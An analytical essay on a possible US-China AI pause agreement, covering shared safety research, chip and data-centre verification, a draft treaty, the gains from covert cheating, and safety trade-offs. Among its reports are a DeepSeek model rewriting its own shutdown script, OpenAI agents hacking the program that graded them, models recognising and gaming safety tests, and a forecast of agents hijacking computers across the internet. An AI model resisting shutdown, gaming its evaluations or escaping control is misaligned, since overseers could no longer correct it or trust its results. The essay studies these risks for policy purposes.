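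Instruction training is the clearest case of safety research that raises capability. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to do what users asked, using a method from alignment research that relies on human examples and ratings. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI published the method, so discussing it with Chinese researchers would give away nothing new. Sharing the data and training recipes that labs use today would give away more, because they are much of what makes one lab's model better than another's.

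### Inspectors and thieves

An inspector who checks that a lab has stopped training larger models could learn valuable things by accident. The compute for a training run is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inspectors can leak more about a training run if they see more of it. An inspector who knew only that a run had used 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations and 20 trillion tokens could estimate that the model had about a trillion parameters, because training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. (In designs that use only part of the model for each token, this gives the size of that part.) Someone with access to the code and experiment logs could learn much more, including which ideas had failed, and a competitor with that information could skip months of experiments.

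But Beijing may not need inspectors to get this knowledge. Parrack warns that American labs are not on track to secure themselves against a state and would probably need the government's help. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

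Stealing an American model's parameters would let a Chinese lab run the model at once and distil it more thoroughly, because the lab could see the probability the model gives to every possible next word. Stolen research would also help the lab build its next model. Either theft could be worth more than years of legal access, so a government that worries about leaks through inspection should first worry about the American labs' ordinary security. If that security stays weak, refusing to share research protects less than it appears to.

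### The case for sharing alignment methods

If a Chinese lab loses control of an AI system, the damage may not stay in China. Safer Chinese models would also protect Americans directly, because prominent American developers now build products on them (Hsiao 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). But in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, according to Anthropic. MacCarthy and Schonander would have the government talks cover alignment and methods of keeping models inside safe environments. They note that nobody yet knows how to secure open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

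Supporters of sharing also point out that much alignment research is already public, so sharing it gives away little. But this weakens their first argument, because Chinese labs already know how to train a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. If their models refuse less often than American ones, the labs probably care less about refusals or don't want to pay for more testing. Another briefing on published methods won't change that, though pressure from Beijing might.

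Sharing unpublished methods could do more for safety, but also more for capability. It makes most sense for problems that neither country has solved, such as how to keep control of systems that do their own research. If China complies with the pause, it can use a better training method to make existing models more useful, but not to produce a stronger one. If it is secretly training a stronger model, the same method could help it finish sooner.

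## What could inspectors check, and what could a cheating party gain?

Inspectors could find most very large data centres with existing methods, but they couldn't rule out a secret project spread over smaller sites. By the square-root rule, a party that secretly used 10% of its compute through a 12-month pause would make about 3.8 months of normal progress. If concessions had doubled its chips and it hid the same share, it would make about 5.4 months. The American lead is roughly three to eight months, so covert development could erase much or all of it.

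Inspectors would have to check that declared chips do only permitted work and that nobody has undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail, because every detection method gets weaker as sites get smaller.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
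|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Chips missing from production and sales records | Smuggled chips, exact locations | Usable now, with gaps |
| Data centre inspection | Undeclared equipment at a known site | Sites that inspectors don't know about | Usable now |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Heavy, constant electricity use | Clusters inside larger electricity users | Works on other hidden loads |
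| Checks on what chips compute | Training on chips meant only to run models | Undeclared chips, some automated research | Pilots |
| Resident evaluators | Forbidden work inside declared labs | Secret projects elsewhere | Usable now, if governments agree |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Projects whose staff stay silent | Usable now, unpredictable |

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to count. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors at a few factories could follow each chip to its data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but has located only about 15% of the total in specific buildings. They expect further tracing would still leave about a million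 chips unaccounted for.

Some of the missing chips may be in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. That is very roughly equivalent to a million H100s. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip, about as fast at calculation as the H200, and is the usual unit for counting compute. The owners might declare their chips if Beijing ordered them to, but American inspectors would have no reliable sales records to check the declarations against. The inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories, because TSMC's records don't cover the chips made there.

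An inspector can easily recognise a data centre from inside, but first has to know which buildings to enter. Satellites help inspectors find the largest ones, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's. A government that disguised its sites could hide larger ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

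Electricity records can reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with cooling use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Few commercial buildings have such a constant load, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were once stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, which used roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts each by Parshall's estimate. The utility compared the power entering its lines with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

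But inspectors can't directly spot a cluster from electricity records if it sits inside a business that already uses far more power. Parshall estimates that finding at least one site in a network of such clusters would often take tens of thousands of visits a year, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make. The study covers only the American grid, and in China foreign inspectors would depend on data from state-owned utilities.

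### What are the chips computing?

At a declared data centre, inspectors would need to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Training usually moves much more data between chips and has its own pattern of power use, so meters on the cables can help. Inspectors could also record a sample of the work and repeat it on trusted machines to check whether the results match.

These checks are still at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that repeats computations from a single rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is running a test in which a government-funded team attacks its monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have reason to be optimistic about these tools because they build them. A single rack is also tiny compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips. According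 to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, rules for data centres could be verified within a few years, with serious effort.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) compares checks based on human oversight, mathematical proof and monitored infrastructure, and says they all need more testing and talks with the authorities. The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits that experiment with helping arms control.

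Governments could start a pause before better verification tools are ready if they accept more intrusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that doesn't work yet. As a last resort, operators could switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm that quite easily, but the owners would lose all the income from those chips.

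The distinction between training and running a model is also becoming less useful. A model that does research can help produce a stronger one without any training. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because a model spends much of that training producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

### Resident evaluators and whistleblowers

Evaluators who work inside a lab can see its plans as well as its chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which inspectors would question staff, examine hardware and use AI agents to search company records. American nuclear power plants have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978. The method needs no new technology, but it would expose trade secrets and works only in labs that the inspectors know about. Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators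 is a useful start, but Beijing would be unlikely to trust the evaluators unless it had helped to choose them.

Whistleblowers are among the few sources that could reveal a secret project of any size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. Governments could pay them, as the American financial regulator does. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

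Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. But automation weakens this method too. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project needs fewer staff, so fewer people can report it.

### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

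The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but developers could use at most 10²³ calculations to train them further. These rules are much stricter than a frontier pause, since they would ban even a new run the size of the one for DeepSeek's V3, a model released in 2024 and trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

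Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and put it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. But the authors seem to doubt the 120-day deadline, since in an appendix they expect registration of the smallest of these clusters to take until the second year.

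Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. China would therefore get much of what it wants on chips by signing, but only under monitoring. The paper treats equipment as the greater risk, because a country could use the agreement to build up its factories and then leave.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, make training much cheaper, improve AI chips, or help people train models outside monitored sites. Work on specialised AI, such as medical AI, stays legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and station auditors in high-risk organisations.

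The research limits would probably be the hardest part to enforce. One study that Scher cites found that about half of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took less compute to develop than eight H100s provide. But researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas work at full scale, and inspectors have a better chance of noticing those experiments.

### Why the limits get harder to hold

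Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to train an equally good model by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the 10²⁴ limit after one year. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² calculations, which 16 H100s can finish in about a week, would achieve what 10²⁴ does today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

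The research ban should slow this trend, and the agreement's council could lower the limits to keep up with it. But each reduction would require inspectors to find smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Can satellites find it, if nobody disguises it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Usually |
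| 1,000 | 12 days | Unreliably |
| 100 | 4 months | No |
| 16 | 2 years | No |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the draft's limit in under two weeks, and satellites might well miss it. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers can also spread training over many small sites, and recommends chip tracking, financial checks and limits on memory.

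A higher limit is easier to enforce at first. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined ban only training runs above 10²⁷ calculations. By Parshall's estimate, a run of that size would take about 20,000 H100s two years and draw 32 megawatts, enough to detect by satellite. But after a year in which the computation needed falls to a third, fewer than 7,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, at a site too small to find reliably by satellite.

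### What would a secret project gain?

Suppose a party's research speed grows with the square root of its compute. Its progress during a 12-month pause, measured in months at its normal speed, is then

progress = 12 × √(hidden compute ÷ normal compute)

If the party hides 10% of its chips, this gives 12 × √0.10, or about 3.8 months. If concessions have doubled its chips, 10% of the new total is 20% of the old one, which gives 12 × √0.20, or about 5.4 months.

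| Share of compute hidden | Months of progress | Months of progress with twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 8.5 |

If China started six months behind and the United States kept its promise, the American lead would shrink to 2.2 months in the first case and to less than three weeks in the second. In both cases, China would finish ahead if it started three months behind, but not if it started eight months behind. The lead may also change before any pause begins. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter controls on chips and distillation could widen it through 2027.

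China would do better if the pause let its labs catch up openly with today's best models. If they spent six months catching up with all their compute, then secretly used 10% of it for the other six, they would finish 1.9 months ahead of the frozen American models. With twice the chips, they would catch up in 4.2 months and finish about 3.5 months ahead.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

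- The party can hide 10% of its compute. If China has the equivalent of 3 million H200s, as assumed earlier for illustration, that is 300,000 chips. A single hidden site with 10,000 would make only about three weeks of progress in a year.
- New chips are as easy to hide as old ones. If inspectors followed every chip supplied under the deal from the factory, the doubling might add nothing to the secret project.
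- Normal research uses all of a party's compute as one project. Several labs actually share it, and by the earlier estimate the leading Chinese lab has almost 40%. A secret project with 10% of China's compute would have about a quarter of that lab's, and could make about six months of that lab's progress.
- The secret project has good researchers and works as efficiently as an open one. Chinese labs also learn from new American models, which would stop appearing.
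- The square-root rule still holds. If AI systems did the research and the exponent were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the two results would fall to 2.1 and 3.6 months.

A cheating party might finish the pause with better methods but no new model, because a training run that takes three months with all of its compute would take 30 months with a tenth of it. It might then train a new model quickly once the pause ended.

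Even a broken pause would slow the cheating party, which would have made 12 months of progress by racing openly. Washington would need to compare a Chinese gain of four or five months during the pause with the progress both countries would have made without one.

### Could Beijing trust the American labs?

Beijing has more to fear from a secret project than Washington does. With nine times China's compute, the United States could match a secret Chinese project that used 10% of China's compute by hiding 1.1% of its own. Chinese inspectors would have to be about nine times as thorough to get the same assurance.

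If the United States hid 10% of its compute, it would make 3.8 months of its own normal progress, or about seven months of Chinese progress at Parrack's speed ratio of 1.9. A lead that Beijing counted as six months would grow to about 13 months. If concessions had doubled China's compute and left America's unchanged, the United States would still have 4.5 times as much compute as China.

Spending widens the imbalance each year. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Kyle Chan noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. During the pause, inspectors would have to track new American data centres as well as existing ones.

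Beijing would also need to know how advanced existing AI was before a pause could freeze it at that level. Inspectors would have to record the labs' unreleased models on the first day, or a lab could later claim that a forbidden model predated the pause.

Chinese inspectors would have some advantages in the United States. Journalists report on new data centres, listed companies publish their spending, and employees can complain in public. But the American government has kept very large projects secret before. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most Americans learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, although the Soviet government had learned of it much earlier from its spies.

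### Inspection in a one-party state

China's government could make inspection easier. It already has a system for registering AI models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) and could add chips to it. It could also order utilities to hand over their records and send police to any company that refused. The US government would have to fight some American companies in court before it could do the same.

The same control would make a state-run secret project harder to expose. Beijing could leave a site out of the register, alter its electricity records and silence its staff. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret data centre could go to prison for leaking state secrets. The draft promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but they would first have to leave China.

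The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it existed but knew little about its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, so an inspected pause should expose cheating sooner. But a secret AI project could be much smaller, and a 17-month delay in detecting it might matter as much as the 17 years it took to learn the scale of the Soviet programme.

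Military sites would be a problem in both countries. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automatic monitoring there. Armies and intelligence agencies would probably refuse anything stricter. But a government could cheat most easily at these sites, and the automatic tools are the ones still in development.

### Who would rule on a violation?

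Under the draft, a country accused of cheating would help decide whether it is inspected and whether it broke the agreement. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. A country that suspects a violation can demand an explanation, which the other must give within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the first country can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Inspectors must get access within 24 hours of the council's approval, but either member can block approval. The council also needs consensus to find that a country has broken the agreement.

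The Chemical Weapons Convention, the authors' model for these inspections, has a tougher rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, and the accused country can't refuse. But no country has ever requested such an inspection. Governments may fear that a fruitless search would embarrass them, or that their rivals would demand one in return.

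Despite the veto, the draft lets a member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project take what it calls protective actions, which range up to cyberattacks and military strikes. The council reviews these actions too, but again can condemn them only by consensus. In practice, each government would judge the evidence for itself, and a nuclear power accusing another might have few options between a diplomatic protest and an attack. The penalties, and ways to stage concessions so that they stop after a violation, are a separate part of the bargain.

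Much of the evidence would also be ambiguous. Inspectors might find 2,000 unregistered chips at a university whose managers said they had misread the rules, or a training run that had slightly exceeded its limit. The American intelligence services might have better proof but refuse to show it, because doing so could reveal their sources. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and no outside body could settle the question before the United States left the treaty.

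Negotiators could adopt the chemical weapons rule, under which inspections go ahead by default. Another option, which Scher suggests, is for an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, to approve searches. But neither government has a good record of accepting outside rulings on its security. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea.

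## Could a deal with China make AI less safe?

A deal could make AI less safe if its concessions helped Chinese labs catch up, or if chips piled up during the pause and labs then used them all at once. Chinese labs publish far less about safety than the best American ones, but one of the most worrying accidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI. A pause that held would probably still do more good than harm, because safety research could continue while models stopped getting stronger.

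### Would a smaller lead leave less time?

Many opponents of concessions see the American lead as time for safety work. McGuire puts the lead at eight months. If he is right, American labs could hold back a dangerous model for up to eight months, work on its flaws and still be first. Concessions or cheating would shorten the lead, leaving the labs less time for this work after the pause.

This counts the time lost after a pause but not the time gained during it. In the earlier example, China has twice its present chips and secretly makes 5.4 months of progress during a 12-month pause. American labs lose 5.4 months of lead but first gain 12 months for safety work. They gain overall if a month of safety work during the pause is worth more than 45% of a month after it. A later month could be worth more, since researchers would then have the dangerous model to study. The extra chips would also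 keep shrinking the lead after the pause, so the total loss could exceed 5.4 months.

American labs would also probably not use their lead to work on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Some made the promise depend on what competitors do, and their closest competitors are mostly each other. Even with an eight-month lead over DeepSeek, OpenAI would have little time for safety work if Anthropic were one month behind.

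### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about close races mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

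A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between teams, *e*, runs from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

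*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

and the leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition. If losing is as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 gives 70%. That supports the case against concessions. But enmity matters just as much as the lead, and a deal that halved both would leave the risk unchanged.

Knowing more about rivals also raises the risk. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

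| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Taking a risk only slightly improves a team's odds of winning if it doesn't know any team's capability, including its own. But if it can see a rival close behind, it knows exactly how much caution it must give up to stay ahead. By this reasoning, inspectors who revealed each country's progress could make the race more dangerous.

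But the model leaves out features that make a pause possible. Each team chooses once, and no team can stop, watch the others and start again if they cheat. Safety depends only on how much caution a team chooses, although in practice much of it depends on research that takes time. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that agreements could move the teams away from the calculated outcomes.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed or stop at any moment. In their model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information about rivals therefore helps when each party can react to it. Inspectors would make a pause more stable while it lasted, but if it collapsed into a final sprint, the information they had revealed could make the sprint more reckless.

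The 2013 model also provides little information about how the laggard behaves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing an AI race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. If governments did the same, a narrower gap might make China more careful and the United States less careful. A game is weak evidence about governments, though, and the finding comes from exploratory analysis.

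### Would careful labs stop while careless ones continued?

A pause could put the least careful developers in front if American labs obeyed it, some Chinese labs did not, and those Chinese labs took less care. In his September essay, in a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei claims that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

Most of the evidence on Chinese labs' safety work concerns what they publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have tested others privately. They also averaged about 95 releases each, so many of the models must have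 been minor versions. Counting companies instead of models gives a better picture. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety group, found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with at least one release in the past year (Thorbecke, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026).

Documents for individual models also have gaps. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* notes that the documents for DeepSeek's V4 omitted safeguards common in American labs. It suggests that Chinese labs may lack the time and money for testing, or may think their models are too weak to be a serious threat.

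Independent tests have found problems in Chinese models. In late November, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs, or 12% with the provider's filters on (ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)). Those filters run on the company's servers, so people who download the model don't get them. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, in Concordia's monitoring, risk stayed low in the GPT and Claude families but rose and then fell in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families.

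CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated think tank, similarly found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, but it ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT anonymized most of its results, which spares the companies embarrassment but leaves users unable to tell which models to avoid.

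The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had seven experts grade companies from several countries. These are some of its grades from July 2026.

| Company | Home country | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | F |
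| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | F |
| xAI | US | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

The three companies with the highest grades are American-owned, but so is xAI, which scored below two Chinese companies. The grades partly measure openness, since the experts worked from public documents and a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer. The grades also predate OpenAI's accident in July.

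Amodei writes that the agents in that accident also tried to hack the program that graded them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Publishing a safety framework doesn't guarantee control. OpenAI has one, but its leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and the Future of Life Institute wants to change that.

Chinese practice is also improving. On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company will test models without server filters before releasing their weights, and an ethics committee must approve the release of the more capable ones. 刘 also doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when they conflict with profit. Briefings listed in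 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, though most of the research groups are at universities (EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026)).

The public evidence therefore supports Amodei's claim that the best American labs are more careful than their Chinese competitors, but "carefully preventing" overstates how careful the American labs are. A pause also would not necessarily leave today's Chinese labs in front. Beijing could force DeepSeek to obey, so a project that continued during the pause would more likely belong to the state, and outsiders know little about how careful such a project would be.

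A deal between Washington and Beijing would also leave out some developers, such as Mistral, which came last in the index. But America and China have about 90% of the world's frontier computing power, so labs elsewhere would have trouble catching up soon. Open weights are a harder problem, because people anywhere could keep modifying the released models during a pause. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release powerful open-weight models.

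### Who would notice an accident in a secret project?

A secret project can't invite outside evaluators or publish its tests. If one of its models escaped, the government behind it would have to choose between warning other countries and hiding its violation. Outside disclosure mattered in OpenAI's accident. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has said he sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company hadn't made the attack public.

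Labs would also keep secrets without a deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. A covert project under a pause would normally have only a fraction of a country's chips, whereas in an open race every lab could use all of its chips and keep its strongest models to itself. Negotiators could reduce the remaining danger by promising lighter penalties to a government that reports its own accident.

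### What if labs restart with far more chips?

A pause on models doesn't stop anyone from building data centres. If compute keeps growing, labs will make faster progress after the pause than before it, and may make up much of the lost time.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much. Its model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute.

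If labs paused for a year at the start of this period while compute kept growing, they would restart with four times the compute and twice the research speed. By Gan's equations, the remaining work would then take about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay the final stage by only five months.

That matters for safety because Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the rise in capability. In his model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at any later level of capability by about 64%, while five months cuts it by about 36%. Safety researchers would have the full year's benefit when work resumed, but that benefit would be much smaller by the time the most dangerous models arrived.

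A deal could preserve more of the delay by limiting new data centres as well as new models, or by making labs return to full speed in stages. Selling China chips during the pause would preserve less of it, unless China had to keep them switched off or use them only for approved work.

### Could negotiators settle for weak standards?

Both governments would have to accept any joint safety standard, and neither would want one that its own labs failed, so the standard might end up close to what the less careful labs already do. That would make AI less safe only if the stricter labs lowered their standards to match. The 1963 test ban left underground nuclear tests legal because the negotiators couldn't agree on how to inspect for them. It was a weak treaty, but it still ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere.

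A weak standard can do harm if companies treat it as enough. Some American labs' pause promises already depend on what rivals do, which shows how this could happen. DeepSeek's policy has a similar weakness. It compares each new model with the best open-weight model and the best closed ones, and applies the lightest rules if the new model is weaker than the best open one. This makes sense for a single release, because copying an ability that is already available adds little danger, but it would be a mistake in a treaty, because each more dangerous release would loosen the rules for the next one.

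The two governments also mean different things by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of its approach would count as unsafe in freer societies. A joint standard could introduce censorship in the name of safety. Negotiators could avoid this by naming specific dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. They would need to define "harmful manipulation" more narrowly, although Google DeepMind also lists manipulation among the risks it covers.

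The two governments could also agree on common tests without exchanging the results. This would protect secrets, but each would have to take the other's word that its models had passed.

### Can researchers study dangers that don't exist yet?

Alignment researchers need models to experiment on, and some problems appear only in capable ones. A pause might therefore stop researchers from finding the next problem. Amodei used a version of this argument against the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He writes that studying the alignment risks of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

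He thinks today's models are different because they can deceive, cheat and act on their own, which gives researchers plenty to study. But new problems keep appearing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. A pause before models had this ability would have kept researchers from studying it.

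Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive whatever models are available. If research on today's models soon stopped yielding much, a long pause would be worth less than he estimates. That seems unlikely to happen during a pause of a year or two, because researchers still understand these models poorly.

The wording of the ban also affects safety research. A frontier pause would let labs retrain existing models, which they do to test many alignment methods. The stricter draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cap such training and so rule out some useful experiments. An exemption for safety research would help, but a lab could also use it to pass off forbidden work as safety research.

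### What could slowing down gain?

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of AI agents like OpenAI's could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is only his forecast, but if he is even roughly right, an extra year or two for alignment would come at a very useful time.

Gan modelled how large the benefit could be. In the model, three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. If the labs keep racing but each has to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance falls only to 53.6%. The 75% starting figure is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, so the exact results deserve little trust. But the comparison still suggests that giving safety research more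 compute can't make up for having less time.

A deal could also weaken the motive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms naturally race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high. In between, they could settle into either, much as in the assurance game, so a deal would help most in that range.

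The third benefit is information, such as shared accident reports. Thorbecke argues that the two countries need to know enough about each other's fears and safety work that suspicion doesn't lead them to develop AI faster. She proposes talks on safety alone, and doesn't want governments to trade chips or tariff relief for safety promises.

Some Chinese experts believe that more chips would improve safety. Several told the Asia Society that American controls leave Chinese labs with less compute for testing (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). They may be right, but the same report found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. Unless a deal included a rule on how the new chips were used, most would probably go to building or running models.

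### Is a Chinese lead the danger?

Much of the case against concessions depends on the claim that the world becomes more dangerous if China leads in AI. Amodei gives two reasons for this in his September essay: Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A country with a better benchmark score still needs factories, minerals, engineers and trained units to field drones. A specific advantage, such as cyberattacks that the other country can't detect or repair, would matter much more than the top benchmark score. McGuire warns that AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks may soon become America's largest security problem. He thinks the danger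 grows as China narrows the gap, even if it never takes the lead.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. That is a little unfair, since Amodei treats the two as alternatives, both bad. But American AI could escape control too. A Chinese lead makes loss of control more likely only to the extent that American labs are better at preventing it, and their advantage looks real but modest.

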